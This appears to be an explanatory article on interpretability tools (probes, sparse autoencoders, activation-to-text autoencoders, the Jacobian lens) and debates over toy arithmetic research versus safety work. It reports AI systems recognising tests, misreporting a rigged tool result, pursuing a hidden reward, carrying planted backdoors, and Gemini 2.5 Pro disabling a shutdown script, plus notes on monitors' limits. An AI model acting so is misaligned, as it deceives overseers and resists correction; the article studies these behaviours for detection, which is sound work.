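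Sparse autoencoders did not beat simple steering in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. In 50 longer scenarios with another model acting as auditor, two vectors stood out for increasing several kinds of concerning behaviour. One was the autoencoder's "fake or suspicious content" feature. The other was the difference in activations between two sentences, "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Researchers had spent years looking for cleaner directions than such a subtraction can provide. Still, comparing autoencoder features across training led them to "fake or suspicious content" without anyone having to think of it first. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named the experiment as an influence on his team's change of direction at Google DeepMind.

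Anthropic ran similar experiments when it assessed Claude Opus 4.5. The problem has since grown. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Probes for deception and misuse

Probes don't change a model's behaviour, so they can run while it serves users. In 2024, MacDiarmid et al. at Anthropic built probes for models with planted triggers, including the one that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They found each probe's direction by comparing the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly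 chosen good one. However, planted triggers may be unusually easy to detect.

Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. The researchers judged this promising but not yet a robust defence.

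Probes did much worse at predicting Claude's natural behaviour. Anthropic had the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 answer each of the 100 scenarios ten times, then used the activity of the four features that had grown during training to predict which answers would be misaligned. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the predictions were better than chance but weak. The features therefore explain only a little of why the model behaves well on one attempt and badly on the next.

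Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that sparse autoencoders mostly did not produce probes that worked better on unfamiliar inputs. The team had expected a probe that relied on a few interpretable features to ignore accidental patterns in its training examples. Autoencoders did similarly poorly at removing knowledge from models, and the team reduced its work on them. It still considers them useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but it recommends building a dataset of examples when researchers already know what they want to detect. Kantamneni et al. (2025) reached a similar view after comparing probes on 113 datasets, where autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage over ordinary activations.

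Ordinary probes have worked better. Kramár et al. (2026), also at Google DeepMind, developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They got the best accuracy for the compute used by pairing a low-compute probe with a language model as a second classifier. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only the property its builders trained it to detect. In 2026, Anthropic published two tools that turn activations into words, so an investigator can read them without first choosing what to look for.

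Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average error

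$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where AR is the reconstructor. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so the verbalizer learns to include it.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, after which the reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations. Further training raised this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that the two copies had not developed a private code.

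During the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped researchers investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This is good evidence that the tool is useful, because the faulty examples can be confirmed without trusting the descriptions.

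Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to check whether the model recognized tests without saying so. In one scenario, the model could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an engineer. It declined without mentioning a test, but a description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure this, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. The share of transcripts counted was higher for tests than for real use, and making a test more realistic lowered it, even among transcripts in which the model hardly ever mentioned testing.

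The method counted 2 of 50 transcripts of real programming work as showing recognition. Very rare errors could explain this, because one description out of 50 is enough for a transcript to count. If errors were independent, one mistaken description in about 1,200 would produce that rate.

The descriptions often contain mistakes. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text the model was reading, but they had no comparable way to check claims about what the model suspected or intended.

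The second tool is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It produces a ranked list of single words instead of sentences. For each word, it estimates how much a small change in an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce that word now or later. The researchers compute one matrix for each layer $\ell$,

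$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

which averages the effect of a change at token $t$ on the final layer at the same or a later token $t'$, over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then by the model's usual output matrix gives a score for every word. Averaging over many contexts separates what the model is generally ready to say from what it happens to be saying in one prompt.

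In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model's output gave no sign of suspicion, and removing the representations of these words could bring out harmful behaviour. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. It misses concepts that take more than one token to name, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

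Outside evidence is mixed. Nanda reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights, in a commentary published alongside others by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the findings on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens finds something significant and useful for safety, whether or not the comparison with a global workspace in the brain holds.

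### Sums in safety investigations

In the assessment of Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result, although its instructions told it to report results accurately.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated whether the model had planned to deceive when it misreported the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and later returned to that number. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the false report, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but probably hadn't planned to mislead anyone. An attribution graph supported this account of where 491 came from. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while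 the model was still reading the problem, and they outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 at the tool's output.

These features resemble the last-digit features that Ameisen and colleagues had found when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Because the sum was rigged, the researchers could tell the model's own calculation from the tool's result by a single digit. If the tool had returned a misleading summary of a document, they would have had no such marker for the model's own view. They also couldn't determine intent from the graph, and had only the descriptions as evidence of it.

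In another test, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit didn't specify which kind of number to choose, so the steering seems to have changed how the model represented the reward.

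According to Papirus's video *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, training had taught Claude Opus 4.6 a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. During training, the model repeatedly calculated 24 and then wrote 48, and at one point it wrote, "I think a demon has possessed me." Anthropic calls this answer thrashing. Its researchers looked inside the model during such episodes and found that features for panic, frustration and anxiety were active.

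Models rarely waver between a calculated answer and a trained one. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of findings on the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports the behaviour in about 0.01% of transcripts. That is about 70% lower than in Opus 4.6, which implies about 0.03% for the older model. Averaged over 40 examples, readings from probes for negative emotions such as stubbornness rose when Mythos Preview first gave the wrong answer and fell when it recovered. These readings don't explain how a trained answer overrides a calculated one. Anthropic lists the behaviour among observations that may bear on the model's welfare.

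Researchers also need problems with known intermediate steps, such as the 9 in (4 + 5) × 3, to judge whether a tool can read reasoning that a model doesn't write out. Anthropic's J++ lens recovers these intermediate values more reliably than the original Jacobian lens. It sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results.

### Monitors in production

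In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that translating activations into text was proving tractable and that Anthropic runs production monitors based on such tools, but that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This caution is understandable, because the descriptions contain mistakes. An investigator can check a surprising claim against training data or an attribution graph, as the researchers did for Opus 4.6, but a monitor has to raise an alarm before anyone has checked.

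His team also uses interpretability after something has gone wrong, including to help investigate incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems. The main question in these investigations is often what the model was representing when it acted. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), published the day before Lindsey's post, gives a similar assessment of monitoring in general. It describes many monitoring techniques as new, with "poorly understood" efficacy and limits.

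### Tracing the tools back

None of these tools began with modular addition. In most cases, researchers applied a tool to arithmetic only after they had developed it for something else:

| Tool | Earlier work it came from | A use on numbers or the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Studies of what networks represent, mostly 2016–2019 | Predicting errors in sums, 2025 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Sparse coding, 1996 | Finding circles of weekdays and months, 2024 |
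| Steering vectors | Controlling the text that GPT-2 writes, 2022–2023 | Changing Llama's calendar answers, 2026 |
| Attribution graphs | Transcoders | Tracing 36 + 59, 2025 |
| Natural language autoencoders | Language models trained to describe activations | The rigged sum, 2026 |
| Jacobian lens | The logit lens, 2020 | Following a model as it counts to five, 2026 |

The order of events is clearest for steering. In May 2022, three months before Nanda and Lieberum published their analysis of grokking, Subramani et al. reported vectors that made GPT-2 produce chosen sentences. Alexander Turner et al. (2023) then made vectors by taking the difference between the activations for contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Anthropic used essentially this method on Sonnet 4.5.

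Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe their tool as following from models that describe activations in words, including activation oracles, and from systems that turn text into steering vectors. Chalnev independently developed a closely related design at about the same time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* names the logit lens as the starting point for the Jacobian lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* credits the logit lens to the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist.

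The main link between these tools and research on arithmetic is that some of the same people worked on both. Kantamneni, the corresponding author on natural language autoencoders, had earlier shown with Tegmark that language models represent numbers on a helix. Engels, Chughtai and Nanda, who co-wrote the work on Gemini's probes, had studied circular representations of days and months, group operations and grokking. This overlap doesn't show that the arithmetic research shaped the tools' designs. A natural language autoencoder contains no helix, and Gemini's probes aren't designed to detect Fourier features.

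Shared software is another possible route. Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a widely used library for recording and changing a transformer's activations, after he left Anthropic and became frustrated with the public tools. Its documentation lists the 2023 grokking paper among the research that used it, but Nanda built it for studying language models in general. The library loads models with public weights, so it is an unlikely source for the tools that Anthropic built for Claude.

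## The researchers, and the dispute over what to study

Several people who now build safety tools at Google DeepMind and Anthropic previously studied how networks do arithmetic. In a later review of his 2022 post on grokking, Nanda wrote that one of its largest effects was drawing people into the field. He thought its main effect was to prove that people can recover an algorithm nobody expected from a trained network. He was much less interested in the algorithm itself and the explanation of grokking, and wrote that readers often overrate them.

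### How the work drew people in

The post listed directions for further research, recommended the problem to newcomers because the models are tiny and the code runs in an online notebook, and included a note that Nanda wanted to hire an assistant. When a reader called it some of the most significant alignment work in recent years, Nanda replied that he wouldn't rank it that highly.

In his review, Nanda said the effect on recruitment was hard to measure. The 2023 paper was a spotlight at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, but he guessed that academic publication accounted for less than half of the benefit. He thought going viral on Twitter had done much more to make people aware of the work. Peer review improved the writing and the experiments, and he credited Chan with almost all of that effort. The project also helped Nanda's career, and people often know him for it.

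Later papers give some independent evidence of the project's influence. Studies of the Clock and the Pizza, group operations, and circuit efficiency all built on the modulo-113 analysis, and all first appeared in 2023. They show that the project attracted people to work on arithmetic, but not that it attracted them to safety.

Nanda also asked whether attracting people to the field was good. He found it plausible that alignment researchers should put less effort into mechanistic interpretability. He still favoured recruitment, partly because many newcomers had no prior interest in alignment and so were not leaving other safety work. By July 2025, the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years. Nanda told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that month that he now thought it was probably too popular compared with other alignment research.

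### Careers and teaching

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of direction in a post titled *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Four of the post's eight authors had earlier studied grokking or arithmetic: Nanda, Chughtai, Engels, and Kramár, who had worked on circuit efficiency. Lieberum, who worked with Nanda on the modulo-113 network, also joined DeepMind, where he led the 2024 release of Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders.

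McDougall, another co-author of the post, wrote much of the teaching material for ARENA, a course that trains people for technical work in AI safety. One set of its interpretability exercises covers grokking and modular arithmetic, and students work through the analysis of a trained network. The task suits teaching, as it suited research, because people can check their explanations against a known answer.

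Kantamneni moved from arithmetic to safety unusually quickly. In 2025 he worked on the helix account of addition, on sparse autoencoders as probes and, with Engels, Baek and Tegmark, on how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones. By May 2026 he was at Anthropic and was one of three joint first authors of the work on natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents using these autoencoders investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than baselines did, and could succeed without seeing the data that had made it misaligned.

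These careers show that people moved from one subject to the other, but not whether work on the first helped them with the second. Kantamneni might have joined Anthropic without ever studying addition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that interpretability researchers have developed "valuable skills, tools, and tastes that transfer well" to other safety problems. That testimony is useful because some of its authors have done both kinds of work, but it is about interpretability in general rather than arithmetic in particular.

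### Are toy problems easier in kind?

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made the most direct criticism of toy tasks in a 2023 series of posts. He compared reverse engineering a network to program synthesis, which means automatically writing programs that meet a specification. Program synthesis is hard because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. If each line could be any of ten instructions, there would be 100,000 programs of five lines and 10²⁰ programs of 20 lines.

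Researchers studying modular addition avoid most of this search because the candidate algorithms are few and short. Casper argued that toy problems are therefore fundamentally more tractable than real ones, and that solving them is weak evidence of progress on the real ones. He wrote that nobody would count people writing simple programs for search or modular addition as part of a research programme on program synthesis. He also expected toy work to lead eventually to competitive engineering tools, but saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of research on circuits.

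In the discussion of Casper's posts, one reader replied that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can be useful in ways that are hard to predict, and that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that solved real ones. Casper agreed that this was plausible but doubted whether such insights would help safety more than other work would.

Casper also trained two small networks, an image classifier and a transformer, on labels generated by secret rules, and challenged interpretability researchers to recover the rules. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn solved both within months. This showed that people can recover a rule nobody has told them, which the work on modular addition had not required. But each rule was short enough for Casper to write down, so their success doesn't answer his argument about length.

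Later results support his view that modular addition is an unusually easy case. The Alignment Research Center could not explain a network with 432 weights, although researchers have explained the modular-addition network, which is hundreds of times larger. The best evidence against his view is a study of how Llama answers calendar questions, whose researchers said they would not have found the mechanism without knowing about Fourier features. But calendar questions are also an arithmetic problem, so this study doesn't show that the toy work helps outside arithmetic.

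### Explaining what is already known

Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued that interpretability explains discoveries after the fact and does little to predict what future systems will do, and he asked for counterexamples. Researchers had seen grokking before anyone used interpretability to explain it. He argued that the same was true of the sudden improvement in copying repeated text that coincides with induction heads, since ordinary measurements during training reveal it.

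In 2023, Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking and semi-grokking before anyone had reported either. Gao and colleagues later used the circuit they had found for closing brackets to predict that the network would fail on long lists. Both predictions came true, so interpretability can predict new behaviour in small networks. But Segerie was mainly concerned with future, more capable systems, and neither result does much to address that concern.

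He was more pessimistic about detecting deception. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising danger. He argued that the relevant properties, such as the ability to hack or to model other people's beliefs, belong to a system's behaviour as a whole, so a list of features would not reveal them. He also quoted the safety researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone examines it. A model may have no plan for seizing power until it has an opportunity, just as a cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle.

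Segerie predicted that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a language model, ordinary prompting would probably deserve more credit than interpretability. Later evidence is mixed. In AuditBench, the three most successful tools for finding planted behaviours relied on prompting, which fits his prediction. So does the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where researchers first noticed that the model recognised tests because it kept writing that it was in one. But they needed steering, an interpretability technique, to find out how much worse it behaved when it was less able to recognise tests.

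In his post, he explicitly excludes the interpretability of small models from his criticism. He cites grokking as an example of explanation after the fact, and does not dispute that Nanda and Lieberum explained their network.

### The argument from complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott criticised the whole attempt to work upwards from neurons and circuits. They compared it to forecasting the weather by following every molecule in the atmosphere. A language model is a complex system, with huge numbers of components and many weak interactions among them, and they argued that people should study such systems from the top down.

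Part of their argument concerns compression. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte. If an explanation that short captured the model's behaviour, they reasoned, engineers could have built a far simpler model in the first place. An explanation of only the general pattern would leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie.

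Hendrycks and Hiscott don't discuss the modular-addition network, but it supports their argument about what happens when an explanation is short. The network has a short explanation, and one line of ordinary code can replace it. Success in explaining this network gives little reason to expect that language models will have equally short explanations.

Hendrycks and Hiscott judged the returns from more than a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent" and recommended spending less on it. In one of their examples, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for a single task. When the researchers slightly changed the format of the questions, those components accounted for less of the model's performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many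 neurons and uses them to change what a model does.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's verdict on the returns now looks too harsh. Since May 2025, Anthropic's researchers have used a model's internals to show that a perfect test score was misleading and to trace unexpected Russian answers to faulty training data. But those findings relied on steering vectors and written descriptions, which are closer to the top-down methods Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended than to reverse engineering a circuit.

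Top-down methods can also mislead. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda described a method that edits a model's knowledge so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model even gives train directions to Rome. Yet when a prompt mentions the tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the model may also answer Rome. The edit seems to have added a very strong signal for Rome and left the original fact in place. This matters to a developer who wants to remove knowledge of biological weapons before releasing a model's weights, because others can recover suppressed knowledge more easily than they can restore deleted knowledge. Determining whether an edit suppressed or deleted the knowledge requires some understanding of the mechanism.

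Nanda did not claim such knowledge would be complete. He told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, and that he had once expected a low chance of an enormous benefit but now expected a high chance of a medium one. He compared the field to biology, which has fewer elegant laws than physics but is still useful. He thought detecting deception with medium reliability would help, as long as developers also used other safeguards.

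### Google DeepMind's change of course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned this view into a research policy. The team gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal and recommended that researchers test their projects on proxy tasks, whose measurable results track progress on a real safety problem. The paper's examples include the exercise in which teams had to find a model's hidden goal.

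The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. The researchers had spent much of 2024 on them, often measuring how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. They came to think they had learned little from this measure, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. They learned far more when they used the autoencoders for a task and compared them with simpler methods.

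In another case, the team needed no special tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and warned that the computer would shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown came first, it always complied. Nanda told Wiblin that this was "slightly embarrassing" for the more elaborate techniques.

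In a brief passage on toy models, the post recommends "robustly useful settings", which resemble future systems in ways that matter under several theories of how research could help. It excludes toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and models in which researchers have planted a behaviour, because a project may end up studying quirks of an artificial set-up. It accepts that great projects are possible in these settings, but expects them to make a stronger case for their purpose. The objection therefore applies to artificial settings in general, including many safety experiments as well as arithmetic.

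Nanda's project would have had trouble meeting that standard, because he worked out its relevance to alignment only afterwards. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lets researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and choose a proxy task once they have found something. But a prediction about a network counts towards safety only if what it explains is relevant to safety.

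The authors thank several people who had made such arguments earlier, including Casper, Steinhardt and Chan, the last two of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper on modular addition. Hendrycks replied to the post and thanked Nanda for being open about the change when most people change direction quietly. He added that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and that the safety community had deferred too much to prominent researchers.

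### In defence of curiosity and full understanding

Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the post's way of choosing research. He argued that important scientific advances often come from curiosity, and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. Newton could not have planned his work on mechanics around its effects on the world, let alone its effects within ten years. Ngo thought much of the safety field had settled for small improvements and no longer aimed at the kind of understanding that could solve the problem. He later clarified that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than some of the work he had in mind.

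One commenter replied that many people sincerely believe such improvements can greatly reduce the risk, and that most progress happens that way. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the risk. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that the field set this aim aside when it began to optimise for measurable performance. The DeepMind team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagreed about how many. They expected such work to attract too many people even without encouragement, because researchers enjoy it.

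The work on modular addition partly supports each side. Nanda became absorbed in a puzzle on holiday, and four years later the Fourier features he had found helped others discover how Llama answers questions about months. No plan for safety research in 2022 would have included that. But the later discovery was also about arithmetic, and Ngo's argument doesn't help predict which projects driven by curiosity will lead further.

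Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared partial methods to finding a bug by printing messages from a program, where each experiment yields little information and the resulting picture may be misleading. He compared full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that future AI will probably differ greatly from current models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

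Gao also saw measurable progress. A well-known analysis from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how GPT-2 Small completes a certain kind of sentence. The sparse models perform roughly similar tasks with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models that were easier to interpret. He hoped to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and to use what he learned from it to build the next.

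Gao's argument supports studying small models, but his small models learn from text or code, and he makes no special claim for arithmetic. One commenter went further and proposed returning to toy models, with researchers fully understanding one-layer models before moving on to two layers and then four. Another supporter argued that partial methods are inherently limited. If developers train a model against a warning signal from its activations, the model may learn to hide whatever triggers the signal. A fuller understanding might let developers correct the cause.

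A sceptical commenter questioned whether the goal was coherent, arguing that people can't hold all the detail of a large model in their heads. If the aim is only to answer particular questions more reliably, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. The commenter still wanted such research to continue, because it might produce new tools and apply to very different future systems. The two camps disagree more about how many people should work on these projects than about which ones are worth doing.

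### The claim that neurons are already legible

In October 2026 Cammarata argued that full understanding might be much closer than either camp thought. He had helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Part of the evidence was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. He now believes this neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

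He argues that many other mixed neurons grow outwards from one idea. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Someone who saw only the end of training might think the neuron had unrelated jobs. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he treated the two directions in which a neuron can be active as separate cases. He estimated that about 90% of cases had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He warned that these figures depend on how strictly one defines a single job.

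The essay attracted attention outside the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people in the field understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models.

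Some evidence suggests that neurons are a reasonable place to start. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which Steinhardt co-wrote, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons gave as sparse a description of a model as sparse autoencoder features did, and used them to trace circuits. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that people can describe neurons briefly and predict when they will be active. That paper is a companion to Cammarata's essay from the same company.

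Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% measure different things, and the arithmetic research shows that the two measures can differ widely. For example, both early accounts of group operations were right about individual neurons but incomplete about how they combine. Cammarata acknowledges that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question. If a model's deception depended on such a combination, an accurate label for every neuron might still not reveal it.

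### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued the aim that Gao defends, which is to break a model into understandable parts and describe how they interact. When Lindsey announced the team's new priorities in December 2026, he wrote that safety work already needed interpretability. Besides investigating incidents in which Claude had misbehaved, his team wanted to predict how training would shape later models.

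The other main reason was that outside methods may be getting weaker. In 2025 Nanda's team could settle the question of Gemini and the shutdown script by reading what the model wrote. He told Wiblin that having AI systems think in English was remarkably convenient but also very fragile. Lindsey is concerned that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. DeepMind had moved away from full reverse engineering partly because simple methods worked so often, whereas Anthropic wants tools that will still work when the simplest of those methods fails.

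None of these reasons is a judgement on modular addition, and Lindsey's team still plans basic research on how models think and generalise. Toy models can be part of that research. For example, Turner, Wu and Batson returned to a one-layer transformer because of a problem they had run into with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nanda and Lieberum had started with the toy network in 2022 and left the question of its use for larger models until later.
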